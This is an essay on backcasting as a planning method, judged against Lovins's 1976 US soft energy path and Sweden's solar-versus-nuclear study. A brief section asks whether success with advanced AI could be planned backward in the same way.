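# Energy transition backcasting and the definition of success for AI development

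## What backcasting is and what it requires of an end state

Backcasting is a planning method in which people choose a desirable future and then work backward to the steps that would lead to it. It grew out of energy studies in the 1970s, when the American analyst Amory Lovins and several Swedish researchers wanted an alternative to official forecasts of ever-rising demand. John Robinson of the University of Waterloo named the method in *Energy backcasting* (1982). Researchers have since applied it to transport, water, farming, cities and household life. Kishita, Höjer and Quist (2024), in *Consolidating backcasting*, found 753 papers from 1973 to 2022 with the word in the title, abstract or keywords. Sweden, the Netherlands, the United States and the United Kingdom produced the most.

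A backcast starts from a future called its end state. The pathway is the sequence of changes that connects the present to the end state, and a milestone is a dated step on the pathway that someone can check. Some governments now make climate policy in roughly this way, setting an emissions goal for 2050 and limits for the years before it. More recently, writers on artificial intelligence (AI) have begun to describe what success with very advanced AI would be. It is an open question whether anyone could plan backward from those descriptions, and we can use the record of about fifty years of energy planning to judge it.

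### Predicting a future and choosing one

Energy planners of the 1970s mostly projected future demand from past consumption, then worked out how much new capacity the country would need. Ilstedt and Wangel (2013), in *Designing Sustainable Futures*, call this "predict-and-provide". A planner who backcasts starts with the amount of energy a society ought to be using in, say, forty years and designs policy to reach it, which makes future demand a choice. Kishita and colleagues warn that forecasts may help bring about the problems that present trends are causing. For example, a country that builds power stations to meet a forecast then has a strong incentive to sell the electricity.

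Robinson's 1982 definition rests on this difference. Geurs and van Wee (2004), in *Backcasting as a Tool for Sustainable Transport Policy Making*, report that it concerns how people could attain a desirable future, not which future is likely. In a later formulation that they also quote, the analyst works back from a particular end-point to the present to determine whether that future is physically feasible, which it may not be, and which policies would be needed to reach it. Quist (2007), in *Backcasting for a sustainable future*, a doctoral thesis on what became of three Dutch backcasting projects, notes that Robinson's aim was to compare several futures by their feasibility and their social, environmental and political implications, not to produce blueprints.

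Börjeson and colleagues (2006), in *Scenario types and techniques*, give the method a place among other studies of the future. They sort scenarios by the question the user wants answered:

- Predictive scenarios deal with what will happen, and their makers think in terms of probabilities and causes.
- Explorative scenarios deal with what can happen. They usually come in sets of widely different futures, so that an organisation can prepare for more than one.
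- Normative scenarios deal with how to reach a specific target.

Backcasting always starts from a goal, which makes it normative. Kishita and colleagues reserve the term for normative scenarios that have to break existing social and economic structures to reach the target, excluding those that reach it within these structures. They also observe that some studies start from a goal without stating why it is preferable, or for whom.

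### Robinson's steps in a Dutch transport study

*Futures under glass* (Robinson, 1990) proposed backcasting for looking 20 to 100 years ahead and outlined its general steps. Quist counts six steps and Geurs and van Wee count seven, but the content is nearly the same. Geurs and van Wee followed the outline in a study of Dutch transport that was part of an OECD project.

The first two steps are to set the study's purpose and scope, then turn the purpose into goals, with numbers wherever possible. The purpose of the Dutch study was environmentally sustainable transport by 2030, including aviation and shipping. Its goals included cutting carbon dioxide emissions to 80 per cent below their 1990 level and nitrogen oxides to 90 per cent below. Next, the analyst describes the present system and the outside variables taken as given. Geurs and van Wee assumed economic growth of 2 to 2.5 per cent a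 year and a population 14 per cent larger in 2030 than in 1990. They also made the strong assumption that other OECD countries, and other sectors of the economy, would make the same cuts.

In the fifth step, the analyst constructs a scenario for the target year and some points on the way to it, and revises it until it is internally consistent. The analyst then works out what people, institutions and governments would have to do to bring the scenario about. Last, the analyst compares the results with the original goals, examines the social, economic and environmental effects, and goes back to revise whatever does not fit.

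Geurs and van Wee concluded that the Netherlands could meet the criteria only with substantially more technical development, strict changes in behaviour, and international changes in economic structures. Measures would have to start soon.

Geurs and van Wee found the outline weak on timing, because Robinson and most of those who followed him had paid little attention to the order of events between the base year and the target year. A country needs at least 15 to 30 years to renew its stock of road vehicles, trains, ships and aircraft. A technology that every vehicle must have in 2030 therefore has to be on sale by 2015 at the latest, and by about 2000 for the slowest fleets. Quist notes that the outline also does not specify who sets the goals, or how. The criteria for what is desirable come from outside the analysis. One answer is participatory backcasting, which took hold in the 1990s and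 in which stakeholders or citizens help to choose the end state and the steps.

### When the method is worth using

The Swedish researcher Karl Dreborg argued in 1996 that backcasting suits some problems much better than others. Quist summarises five conditions that favour it. The problem is complex and persistent. It calls for major change. Dominant trends are part of it, as with Dutch car traffic, which grew by about 25 per cent in the 1990s despite policies to curb it. Markets do not deal satisfactorily with the problem's externalities, meaning costs that fall on people outside a transaction. The time horizon is long enough for alternatives that take a long time to develop.

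Climate change easily meets all five. That may be one reason the method has mainly been used for environmental questions. As late as 2007, Quist found that researchers had hardly applied it to other kinds of complex problems.

Mattias Höjer, of the KTH Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm, adds a further check between setting a goal and imagining the future that fulfils it. As Kishita and colleagues describe it, the analyst considers whether the goal seems reachable without structural change. If it does, ordinary planning is enough and no backcast is needed. Ilstedt and Wangel likewise require a target that society cannot reach without major changes. In an earlier version that Quist reports, Höjer and a colleague compared the vision with the most reliable forecasts and went on to backcast only if the forecasts fell short of it.

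Backcasters still need forecasts to compare with their goals. That comparison requires a fairly precise goal, and a goal too vague for it is probably too vague to plan from.

### Three forms of end state

An end state can be a measured target, a full picture of a society, or a set of conditions to satisfy. The choice strongly affects what a planner can do next.

Wilson, Tansey and LeRoy (2006) compare four backcasting studies in *Integrating Backcasting & Decision Analytic Approaches to Policy Formulation*. One of them, a Dutch project called COOL, started from a numerical target of cutting greenhouse gas emissions 80 per cent by 2050. Anyone with the emissions inventory can tell how far the country still has to go. But the target leaves open almost everything about how people would live, and the COOL participants worked with two quite different images of the future, one built around market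 dynamics and the other around social adaptability.

A full picture of the end state includes details that a number leaves out. Höjer and colleagues wrote six scenarios of Stockholm in 2050, covering travel, housing, food, consumption and how residents spend their time. The scenarios were still based on a number. The researchers divided the world's energy equally among its inhabitants, counted the energy in imported goods towards the country that uses them, and estimated that energy use would have to fall by 60 per cent. Ilstedt and Wangel, who used these scenarios as the starting point for a design project, argue that most backcasting scenarios are too abstract and statistical to mean much to people who are not planners or policy-makers. They also see a risk in adding detail, since readers may reject a whole scenario over something irrelevant, such as the look of an electric car.

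The OECD transport project began with a set of conditions, which Geurs and van Wee give as its definition of sustainable transport. Transport must not endanger public health or ecosystems, and it must meet people's needs for access. It must use renewable resources more slowly than they regenerate, and non-renewable ones more slowly than renewable substitutes develop. Conditions like these are attractive because many different transport systems could satisfy them, so people can agree on them without agreeing on a way of life.

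Nobody can work backward from the definition as it stands, so the project had to convert it into targets. The researchers took international guidelines for pollution and environmental quality, found that actual levels typically exceeded them by a factor of two to five, and derived cuts of 50 to 90 per cent, including 80 per cent for carbon dioxide. These targets were all environmental and left out access, which was part of the definition. The analysts considered social and economic goals only afterwards, when they assessed impacts.

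Companies that use The Natural Step, a Swedish backcasting method for businesses, have to make the same conversion. Quist lists its four principles as decreasing resource use, diminishing emissions, safeguarding ecosystems, and fair and efficient use of resources. A firm has to derive its own criteria from these before it can plan, because a principle such as "diminishing emissions" doesn't specify how far emissions should fall.

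Conditions can also be negative. Quist notes that Robinson allowed for backcasts about how to avoid an undesirable future. Such an end state rules out one outcome and leaves all the others open.

### The backward step

Quist found that the step that gives backcasting its name, looking back from the future, is less developed than the others. Of the four well-known approaches the thesis compares, only two make this a separate step, and neither provides specific tools for it. In the three Dutch projects, too, the backward step had fewer prescribed methods than the other steps, and participants often did it intuitively. Wilson and colleagues question whether backcasting studies always work backward. Some do, but in others the analysts start from today and sketch a route forward to an end-point they have already chosen. They also find that backcasts often have only weak links to present policy.

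Quist does not think this is fatal, and values looking backward mainly as a way to get people thinking outside their usual frameworks. That view is reasonable if the purpose is to learn or build support, but less reassuring if the purpose is to make a plan. Without a procedure for the backward step, the planner has to rely on whatever is already known about how the end state depends on things people can change now.

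The Cynefin Company (2012) argues in a blog post, *Backcasting*, that political support for energy policies may be very uncertain, but that scientists and engineers can determine objectively whether the necessary steps are feasible. This is true of fuels and engines, but less obviously true of the Dutch transport study, whose conclusion depended on changes in behaviour and in the international economy that engineers could not confirm were feasible.

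### Terms from AI

Discussions of success with AI rely on three terms. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. Alignment means making an AI system pursue the aims its developers or users intend. An existential risk is a risk of existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or another disaster that would permanently destroy most of humanity's potential. Many researchers fear that developers will build a superintelligence before they know how to align it, and that people could then permanently lose control of events.

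Several of Dreborg's conditions seem to fit AI development, especially the one about dominant trends. The long time horizon fits less well, because Robinson had at least 20 years in mind and AI capabilities now change noticeably within months. Alignment also has no agreed unit comparable to the tonne of carbon dioxide, although researchers have many tests for it.

### Five questions for an end state

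Five questions help to show whether anyone could plan backward from a given end state.

1. What observable condition counts as success? People who dislike the plan should still be able to tell whether the condition holds. An 80 per cent cut in emissions passes. "Sustainable transport" does not, until somebody converts it.

2. What known relation ties that condition to present quantities? Carbon dioxide from cars depends on how many there are, how far they go and how much fuel they burn, so a planner can calculate what a given change in any of these would contribute. Without a relation of this kind the planner is guessing which steps matter.

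3. Who chose the end state, and who can change it? The OECD project derived its 80 per cent from environmental criteria alone. The Kyoto target of the same period was a 6 per cent cut, which Geurs and van Wee describe as a compromise between environmental and economic consequences. The two numbers differ so much largely because different people, with different things to answer for, arrived at them.

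4. Does each step have a date, and someone whose job it is? Kishita and colleagues describe a version of the backward step in which participants ask what has to change, how, and who would do it. Many backcasts stop after the "what".

5. What happens when someone misses a step? Dutch government plans of 1989 and 1990 called for carbon dioxide from road traffic in 2000 to be no higher than in 1986, and 10 per cent lower by 2010. Emissions from Dutch transport rose by about 30 per cent in the 1990s. A government in that position can tighten the later steps, move the goal or carry on as before, and it makes a difference whether the plan settles in advance which of these it will do.

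## Lovins's soft energy path for the United States, 1976 to 2025

Amory Lovins was a 28-year-old consultant physicist for the environmental group Friends of the Earth when *Foreign Affairs* published his best-known article. *Energy Strategy* (Lovins, 1976) compared two energy paths that the United States might follow over the next 50 years. Lovins wrote that his chart of the path he preferred "works backward from a strategic goal", six years before Robinson named the method backcasting. The chart ended in 2025, so anyone can now compare it with what the country did.

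### The hard path and the soft path

The hard path continued existing federal policy. For the years up to 2000, Lovins combined recent projections from federal agencies, Exxon and the electricity industry. Under these projections, the United States would have 450 to 800 nuclear reactors, 500 to 800 huge coal-fired power stations and at least 1,000 new coal mines by 2000. Most official projections put total energy use that year at 130 to 170 quads (quadrillion British thermal units), against about 75 in 1976. Lovins thought the country could not afford the hard path. The first ten years alone would take about three-quarters of net private investment, compared with the quarter that the energy sector had recently needed. He also warned that burning so much coal would make a doubling of atmospheric carbon dioxide early in the 21st century "virtually unavoidable".

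On the soft path, energy use would reach about 95 quads in 2000 and then gradually decline, while renewable sources grew until they met nearly all needs in 2025. Robert Bradley, a free-market writer hostile to the idea, gives the path's total for 2025 in *Remembering the Birth of Conservationism* (2011) as 75 quads, about the same as in 1976.

Lovins defined "soft" technologies as those that use renewable flows such as sun, wind and vegetation. They also had to be diverse, easy for ordinary people to understand and use, and matched to the task in scale, location and energy quality. Giant solar collectors in the desert did not qualify, nor did nuclear fusion. A country could therefore run entirely on renewable energy and still not be on the soft path.

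The end state was partly a quantified target and partly a picture of a society. Lovins did not want readers to rely too heavily on the numbers, and in a footnote he called the proportions "only indicative and illustrative". He added that nobody would have to commit to the details of the 2025 energy economy before 2000.

### Working back from end uses

Lovins started from what people wanted energy for, not from a forecast of demand. About 58 per cent of the energy that reached American users provided heat, and 38 per cent provided motion, mostly in vehicles. Only about 8 per cent went to uses that needed electricity, and Lovins compared heating a room with electricity to "cutting butter with a chainsaw". Yet electricity already met 13 per cent of end-use needs, and generating it consumed 29 per cent of the country's fossil fuels, because a power station turns about two-thirds of its fuel into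 waste heat.

Lovins next worked out how little energy each job could take. He distinguished "technical fixes", which deliver the same service with less energy and already pay for themselves, from "social changes" such as car-pooling. Technical fixes include insulation, heat pumps, better engines and cogeneration, in which a factory makes electricity from steam it already produces. He thought technical fixes alone could double the efficiency of energy use by about 2000 or shortly afterwards. Between 2010 and 2040, energy use per person could fall to a third or a quarter of its 1976 level.

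He also wrote that saving the equivalent of a barrel of oil a day generally took less than $8,000 of investment, and at most about $25,000, whereas delivering the same amount of energy as electricity from a new nuclear plant took $200,000 to $300,000.

This is a much more explicit backward step than the intuitive ones Quist found in the Dutch projects, because it connects a service to an amount of energy, and that energy to an investment, by relations that engineers can check. The supply side was more speculative. Lovins calculated that an industry 10 to 14 times the size of American brewing and wine-making, measured in gallons, could replace a third of the country's gasoline with alcohol from crops and waste. If vehicles became three times as efficient, that industry could fuel all of them. The calculation gives the size of the industry required, but not how quickly anyone would build it.

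### A fossil-fuel bridge and an exclusive choice

Renewables could not take over at once, so Lovins proposed using fossil fuels "briefly and sparingly" until they could. His plan relied mainly on coal, burned in fluidised beds. These keep hot particles of sand or ceramic suspended in a stream of air, so that the fuel burns cleanly even in a small device. Coal mining would peak at less than double its starting level. The equipment would be designed so that renewables could replace the coal later. For example, a neighbourhood hot-water tank might be heated by a coal burner at first and eventually by solar collectors.

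Lovins's most contentious claim was that the two paths exclude each other. He argued that reactors and giant coal plants would absorb the money, skills and political attention that the soft path needed, and build up institutions opposed to it. The country would also use up the cheap oil and gas that could have paid for the transition, and he wrote that "we shall not have another chance to get there."

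Lovins wanted the United States to phase out nuclear power, remove energy subsidies, charge customers what new supplies really cost, and reform its building codes. He gave few of these steps a date and assigned hardly any to a specific body.

Critics responded quickly. The book *Soft vs hard energy paths* collected ten hostile essays, including "The Road Not Taken–and Wisely So". A later survey asked nearly 200 energy experts to grade the major studies of the 1970s from A to E. Those who favoured growth and nuclear power gave the soft path an E for quality, while those with environmental sympathies gave it an A minus. Both groups gave it an A for the attention it received. Expert opinion on its quality was split along these lines, so it was a poor guide at the time to whether Lovins was right.

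### Demand in 2000

The United States used 98.8 quads of energy in 2000, according to the *Monthly Energy Review* (2018) from the Energy Information Administration (EIA), the federal energy statistics agency. The soft path's figure of 95 quads was about 4 per cent too low. In Trellis' 40-year retrospective, *A trip down the soft energy path*, Lovins reduces the gap to 0.8 per cent by adjusting for actual economic growth.

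Most forecasters did far worse. In *What Can History Teach Us?*, an independent review of long-range US energy forecasts, Craig, Gadgil and Koomey (2002) found that nearly all those from the 1970s were too high. The last official forecast before the 1973 oil embargo was almost twice actual use. A 1979 forecast by the economists Hudson and Jorgenson was still more than 60 per cent too high, although its assumptions about oil and electricity prices in 2000 were about right.

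Lovins's article mentions another low estimate, made in June 1976 by the Institute for Energy Analysis at Oak Ridge. The institute expected the United States to use 101 to 126 quads in 2000 and thought the lower end more probable. That lower end was 2 per cent above actual use, closer than Lovins's own figure. The institute also assumed a far more modest conservation programme than he did.

The path was less accurate about the direction of travel. As Craig and colleagues note, it has energy use falling by the end of the century, whereas actual use grew by 1.7 per cent a year in the 1990s. After 2000 growth more or less stopped, but the decline that Lovins described did not follow. EIA's *Monthly Energy Review* (2026) gives 96.7 quads for 2000 and 96.3 for 2025. (The figure for 2000 is lower than in the 2018 edition because the agency has changed how it counts renewable electricity.)

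### Supply in 2000 and 2025

The supply side of the path failed by a wide margin. The article's text does not give a renewable share for 2000, and later writers disagree about what its chart implies. Vaclav Smil, an energy scholar and persistent critic, puts it at 33 per cent in Scientific American's *A Global Transition to Renewable Energy Will Take Many Decades*. Craig and colleagues give 26 per cent, but the shares they list for the path add up to only 75 per cent, so at least one must be wrong. Both estimates are far above the actual share, which was 4 per cent on the current method of counting and 6 per cent on the older one. Wind and solar together supplied about a tenth of a quad.

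| | Soft path | Actual, current counting | Actual, older counting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total use, 2000 | about 95 quads | 96.7 quads | 98.8 quads |
| Renewable share, 2000 | 26 or 33 per cent | 4 per cent | 6 per cent |
| Total use, 2025 | about 75 quads | 96.3 quads | roughly 102 quads |
| Renewable share, 2025 | virtually all | 9 per cent | roughly 14 per cent |

Fossil fuels still supplied 82 per cent of the country's energy in 2025, and nuclear power about 9 per cent. Even the 9 per cent from renewables overstates progress along the soft path, because the EIA counts hydroelectric dams and desert solar plants of any size as renewable.

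### Two ways of counting wind and sunlight

Statisticians can measure a coal plant's primary energy by the heat content of its fuel, but a wind turbine burns no fuel, so they have to decide how much primary energy its electricity represents. Until 2023 the EIA counted the fossil fuel that an average power station would have burned to make the same electricity. It now counts only the energy in the electricity itself, 3,412 Btu per kilowatt-hour. EIA's *Alternative Measures for the Energy Content of Noncombustible Renewables* (2024) explains that this follows international standards, and that the old comparison makes less sense as new renewables begin to displace other renewables.

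The change in accounting method cut the recorded contribution of wind, solar, hydroelectric and geothermal power by more than half, because fossil-fuelled plants lose more than half their heat. The figure for biomass stayed the same because biomass is burned. Renewables supplied 11 per cent of US energy in 2017 by the older method and 8 per cent by the current one.

The older figures for 2025 in the table are a rough estimate. They apply the 2017 ratio between the two methods and assume that biomass made up 57 per cent of renewable energy, the share GreentechLead's *U.S. EIA* reports for November 2025. Renewables have a much larger share of electricity than of total energy. They generated nearly 26 per cent of US electricity in 2025, according to GreentechLead's *US Renewable Energy Hits 26% of Electricity in 2025*.

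Whether the share is 9 or 14 per cent, it is far short of "virtually all". The choice of method does matter for smaller milestones. *How Energy Sources Have Changed Throughout U.S. History* (Francis and Comstock, 2024) reports that American renewables overtook coal in 2023 on the current method and in 2019 on the older one. A plan that included this milestone would have had to specify the method in advance.

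The method of counting energy use also affects comparisons with other forecasts. In 2007 the Department of Energy expected the country to use 124 quads in 2025. By the current method, that was 29 per cent too high, while actual use exceeded Lovins's 75 quads by 28 per cent. The older method, which the department was using in 2007, puts actual use closer to the department's forecast and further from Lovins's figure. However, Lovins was looking 49 years ahead and the department 18.

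### Why renewables came late

Lovins mostly blames policy. He had based the path on "aggressive support" for soft technologies, but by his count federal policy was largely hostile to them in 32 of the 40 years after 1976. Congress also left car efficiency standards almost unchanged for about 25 years, and oil demand stayed high. Renewables began growing rapidly around 2010, roughly 35 years late.

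Lovins admits one main error, about natural gas. In 1976 experts thought gas was a scarce by-product of dwindling oil, and his chart put the two together in one shrinking band. From 1978 to 1987, federal policy banned gas from power stations and promoted coal instead, but gas turned out to be abundant. He writes that he would have made gas the transitional fuel if he had known that gas was abundant.

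Smil doubts that better policy would have been enough. In his *Scientific American* article, he argues that any global transition to renewables will take many decades, and he treats Lovins as the first in a line of people who expected it to be quick. This is a strong objection to the path's timing, because in 1976 renewables, mostly dams and wood, supplied only a few per cent of American energy, and the path needed them to supply nearly all of it within 50 years.

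Mainstream analysts, by contrast, expected wind and solar to grow much more slowly than they did. *Infographic*, from the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME), shows that official forecasts made between 1979 and 2015 put the renewable share of US electricity in 2020 at 8.1 to 15.6 per cent. Smil is right that the soft path assumed far too fast a transition, but these forecasts do not show that slow growth was inevitable.

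The technologies that succeeded also differed from those Lovins was counting on. In 1976 he emphasised solar heating, alcohol fuels and small wind machines, and classed cheap photovoltaic cells, which turn sunlight directly into electricity, as "exotic" and inessential. According to *The Road Not Yet Taken*, an anniversary essay from RMI, the institute Lovins co-founded, the cost of solar panels has since fallen by 99.9 per cent. Renewables seem very unlikely to have grown as he hoped without most of that fall. Earlier support might have made costs fall sooner, but probably not as early as the 1980s.

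### Judging a backcast that nobody followed

Lovins insists that the soft path was never a forecast. The science writer Alexis Madrigal, quoted in a RenewEconomy piece on failed predictions, calls it more of a "could/should". A backcast of this kind is a claim that the country can reach the end state by a certain date if it adopts certain policies. If the country does not adopt them, missing the date does not disprove the claim. Smil's 33 per cent is therefore weaker evidence against Lovins than it would be if he had made a forecast.

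This defence is valid, but it can excuse almost any failure. Lovins never specified how much support would be "aggressive", and he decides which years were hostile. A backcaster who lists the necessary policies beforehand, with dates, has far less room to explain a failure away. A plan also has to consider whether anyone will carry it out. Lovins acknowledged serious institutional obstacles, including more than 3,000 conflicting building codes, but he gave no reason to think that the federal government would overcome them on schedule.

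Some parts of a backcast, including its factual premises, can be tested whatever governments do. Much of the urgency in the 1976 article came from the belief that oil and gas were running out and that the country had the means for only one more transition. The abundance of gas undermined that belief, and no change in federal policy would have made it true.

The claim that the paths exclude each other is also testable, and it has not held up well. Lovins thinks events have confirmed it, because the two kinds of technology compete daily for market share and political influence, but technologies can compete without excluding each other. Between 2005 and 2017, American coal use fell by about 40 per cent while wind power grew 13-fold, on a grid designed for large power stations. RMI now describes the soft path as more accessible than ever, which is hard to reconcile with the warning that there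 would be no second chance. The more modest claim that decades of investment in coal plants delayed renewables is probably right.

The closest thing to a test of the soft path comes from places that adopted some of its policies. Lovins says that California pursued its own soft path. Craig and colleagues say that the state's energy commission studied what people used electricity for and correctly concluded in the 1970s that growth in demand would slow. Its analysis became part of state law and later federal law, and utilities cancelled many planned power stations as a result. Bradley counters that California's subsidies for renewables led to the country's highest power prices and eventually to the electricity crisis of 2000 and 2001. Craig and colleagues blame other causes, including a dry winter, simultaneous plant shutdowns and loopholes that let suppliers manipulate the market. California's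 experience supports the demand side of the path, but it is much weaker evidence on whether a whole country could have run on renewables by 2025.

Lovins expected that in the 1990s soft technologies would begin to overtake even the most optimistic official projections for nuclear power. In 1995 all American renewables, including old dams, supplied less energy than the nuclear plants actually running. Anyone using milestones to track the path could have seen then, 30 years before its end date, that supply was badly behind. But the country had not adopted the path, so nobody was responsible for speeding it up or choosing a new date. RMI's essay does not set a new date for a fully renewable supply either.

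### What the accurate total is worth

The match in 2000 is good evidence that the demand side of Lovins's end state was feasible, whatever caused the match. In 1976 some analysts still predicted economic calamity unless Americans kept using far more energy than other nations. Lovins argued that the economy could grow while energy use rose only slowly, and that is what happened. By 2015 the United States used 56 per cent less energy per dollar of output than in 1975.

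The match is weaker evidence for Lovins's account of how it would happen. Bradley attributes it to a "lost decade of demand growth" caused by fuel shortages, price spikes and recession. The timing partly supports Bradley, since the country used slightly less energy in 1985 than in 1980 and then returned to steady growth. But price spikes cannot fully explain the match, because Hudson and Jorgenson's forecast was wrong even though it assumed roughly the right prices. Models of that type give the right total only if the analyst puts in prices several times higher than the real ones. Americans had made lasting changes in how efficiently they used energy. High prices may have started those changes, and Lovins himself wanted customers to pay the full cost of new supplies.

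A correct total can also come from errors that cancel out. Craig and colleagues describe a 1963 study by the research institute Resources for the Future that was almost exactly right about energy use in 1980. It underestimated growth in the 1960s and did not account for the oil embargo that slowed growth in the 1970s. Lovins's figure rested on many engineering calculations, so its accuracy was probably not just luck, but one matching year is not enough to be sure.

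Lovins wrote that the difference between the soft and hard paths "rests not on how much energy is used" but on the technical and political structure of the energy system. Smil criticized the soft path for this in 1987, objecting that its goal was "a social transformation rather than simply a provision of energy" (reprinted in Bradley, 2016, *'Lure of the Renewables' (Vaclav Smil in 1987 for today)*). Such a goal is not a flaw in a backcast. But both Lovins and Smil treat the structure of the energy system, rather than total energy use, as the test of the soft path. In 2000, the United States matched the soft path's total energy use, but almost entirely with the hard path's fuels.

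## Sweden's choice between a solar and a nuclear future

Three Swedish researchers, Måns Lönnroth, Thomas B. Johansson and Peter Steen, treated the nuclear future more fairly than Lovins, who had described the hard path in order to argue against it. They worked for the Secretariat for Futures Studies, which Sweden's Social Democratic government had founded in 1973 to inform policy and public debate. Lönnroth was a physicist and a Social Democrat, Steen an engineer active in the Liberal party, and Johansson a nuclear physicist who belonged to the national nuclear inspectorate. Between 1975 and 1978 they designed two energy systems for about 2015, Solar Sweden and Nuclear Sweden. Kishita and colleagues count this work among the early energy backcasts. The final report, *Sol eller uran* ("Sun or uranium"), was published in 1978 and appeared in English as *Solar Versus Nuclear* in 1980.

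### Two energy systems for 2015

Sweden had no oil, gas or coal of its own and got about 70 per cent of its energy from imported oil. The researchers expected that this oil would run short within decades or that exporters would withhold it. They rejected gas and coal partly for the same reasons, and coal also for its pollution. That left uranium and renewable energy.

*Framtidens fragmentering* (Haikola, 2023), a history of the Secretariat, shows that both the solar and the nuclear future continued the economic and population trends of the 1970s, with the economy doubling by 2015. Solar Sweden could supply not much more energy than the country was already using, so the economy would have to double with little growth in energy use.

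Despite its name, Solar Sweden would have depended heavily on burning plants grown for fuel. *Sweden beyond oil* (Lönnroth, Johansson and Steen, 2019), a reissued chapter from the early 1980s, estimated that energy plantations would supply up to 280 terawatt-hours (TWh, or billion kilowatt-hours) a year, well over half of all the energy Sweden used at the time. The plantations would cover 2.9 million hectares, about 7 per cent of the country's land. Solar heat, wind and the existing hydroelectric dams would provide much of the remaining energy.

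Nuclear Sweden kept the dams too, but relied on reactors the industry already had or was planning. Sweden had plenty of low-grade uranium and many suitable sites, but Johansson argued in 1976 that the country could not be self-sufficient because it needed other countries to enrich and reprocess its fuel. In the long run it would probably need breeder reactors, which make plutonium fuel as they run.

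The two systems cost nearly the same in total. Nuclear power was expensive in the long run, but much of what it needed was already in place. Renewables required heavy investment early on, but their costs would later fall. Lönnroth and his co-authors calculated that the economy could double even if energy became two or three times as expensive, provided that labour productivity rose by 2 per cent a year overall and by 5 per cent in goods production.

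### What the costs could not settle

The solar and nuclear futures were roughly equal in growth and cost, so the researchers compared the kind of society each would encourage. They thought that technology strengthens some existing tendencies and weakens others, but does not determine how people live.

Nuclear Sweden would require large plants, central control and highly specialised staff. Households would be comfortable but would neither understand their energy supply nor be responsible for it, and the researchers thought this might add to a sense of alienation. Solar Sweden would have smaller plants adapted to local conditions, often serving a single neighbourhood. People would have to cooperate to run them and could understand how they worked.

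Although the plants in Solar Sweden would be small, Lönnroth expected the government to do much more planning, because someone had to steer research, hold down consumption and distribute energy fairly across the country. In a 1976 newspaper interview he listed limits that might be necessary on the number of private cars, the size of homes and holiday travel. When a reader objected to so much regulation, he replied that voluntary measures would not achieve much. Many opponents of nuclear power instead imagined a society of self-sufficient local communities, and could support Solar Sweden without noticing the disagreement.

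The researchers said little about radiation or nuclear waste. Lönnroth said in a 1978 debate that people opposed nuclear power mainly because they feared rule by experts and distrusted institutions, and less because of specific safety risks. He probably underestimated the fear of accidents, given how strongly the accidents of 1979 and 1986 affected Swedish politics.

The choice between solar and nuclear power also involved effects on the landscape. Solar Sweden would have needed an enormous area of plantations. According to *Potential for Worldwide Displacement of Fossil-Fuel Electricity by Nuclear Energy*, one of the original reasons for building reactors was to save four major rivers from hydroelectric dams.

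Haikola reports that another historian, Jonas Anshelm, considers the study technocratic because it dealt mostly with how to build each system and hardly with the society that would result. Haikola disagrees, citing the researchers' concern with expert power and public trust. The book's structure partly supports Anshelm, since it leaves values to the last of its eight chapters. But the earlier chapters made that discussion necessary by showing that neither system was far cheaper, as most readers would otherwise have chosen on cost alone.

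### Choosing without a decision

The researchers advised Sweden not to choose yet and to preserve its "freedom of action", a phrase that almost everyone in the debate used. For supporters of nuclear power, it meant freedom from oil exporters. *A Question of Utter Importance* (Ekberg and Hultman, 2021) quotes the prime minister, Olof Palme, using it in 1975, the year his government committed to more reactors.

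Lönnroth and his colleagues argued that a neutral government would get Nuclear Sweden by default. Nuclear power received much more research money. The electricity industry largely set its own tariffs and terms of competition, which favoured large, capital-intensive plants, and governments rarely questioned its demand forecasts. The researchers compared the process to a zip, in which each small decision fits into the one before. Decisions taken 10 to 20 years earlier had already narrowed the choices of the late 1970s. The state would therefore have to favour renewables deliberately to keep both options open. The book proposed a plan for the 1980s that would reduce oil use without committing the country to either future.

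Later events partly support this argument. Ekberg and Hultman note that Sweden spent heavily on renewable energy research from 1975, but that little of it influenced policy until the 1990s. Nuclear power also created demand for its own electricity. *Tjernobyl plus 20* (Lönnroth, 2006) describes electric heating as a key market for the new reactors, and calls wind power a "step-child" of the electricity industry that had only recently begun to grow quickly. But the researchers, like Lovins, went too far in treating the two kinds of investment as mutually exclusive. Swedish wind power rose from 18 TWh in 2017 to 40 TWh in 2024 while reactors were still running.

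### The 1980 referendum

In 1973 Sweden had one commercial reactor, and the government envisaged 24 by the start of the 1990s. Two years later it reduced the plan to 13 by 1985. Opposition to nuclear power helped the Centre Party's leader, Thorbjörn Fälldin, to end 44 years of Social Democratic government in 1976. One of his first decisions was to allow a second reactor to start at Barsebäck, which he had promised never to do.

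Erik Grafström, who chaired the state power company Vattenfall and led the study's reference group, then suggested making nuclear power a "parenthesis". Sweden would finish the planned reactors, run them as long as they lasted and build no more. In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down, less than six months before a Swedish election. Lönnroth writes that the Social Democrats did not want to fight the election over nuclear power, and a referendum removed the issue from the campaign.

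Swedes voted in March 1980 on three options:

- Option 1, which the conservative Moderates backed, would complete up to 12 reactors and then phase out nuclear power as fast as the need for electricity allowed. It received about 19 per cent.
- Option 2, from the Social Democrats and Liberals, had the same timetable but added energy saving and public ownership of major power plants. It received about 39 per cent.
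- Option 3, from the Centre Party and the Communists, would add no reactors and close the six in operation within ten years. It received just under 39 per cent.

Every option on the ballot ended in a phase-out, so nobody could vote for Nuclear Sweden. Nobody could vote for Solar Sweden either, and the argument over option 3 was mostly about what could replace the reactors by 1990. *Kärnkraft och kol*, an editorial in Svensk Tidskrift before the vote, argued that only coal and oil could replace the 58 TWh a year expected from 12 reactors. A motion in the Riksdag, the Swedish parliament, quoted the government's own forecast for 1990 of at most 3 TWh from solar heat and 1 TWh from wind, out of 510 TWh. The forecast was reasonable for the next ten years, but it had little bearing on what renewables could do by 2015.

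After the vote, Parliament set 2010 as the final date for the phase-out (Wikdahl, 1991). Politicians had calculated this date by assuming that the last reactor would start in about 1985 and run for 25 years.

### How the 2010 date lapsed

The decision set an end date but no schedule for closing reactors before then. After the Chernobyl disaster of 1986, 78 per cent of Swedes wanted to abolish nuclear power. In 1987 the government decided to start closing Barsebäck in the mid-1990s, but it could not agree on terms with the trade unions, and in 1990 it gave up the early start. A new agreement in 1997 led to the closure of Barsebäck's two reactors, in 1999 and 2005. The other plants increased their output and largely made up for the loss. By 2004 only 36 per cent still wanted to abolish nuclear power.

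According to Bergenäs's *Sweden Reverses Nuclear Phase-out Policy*, the government changed course on 5 February 2009. Parliament repealed the phase-out in June 2010, with ten reactors still running, and allowed companies to replace old reactors with new ones.

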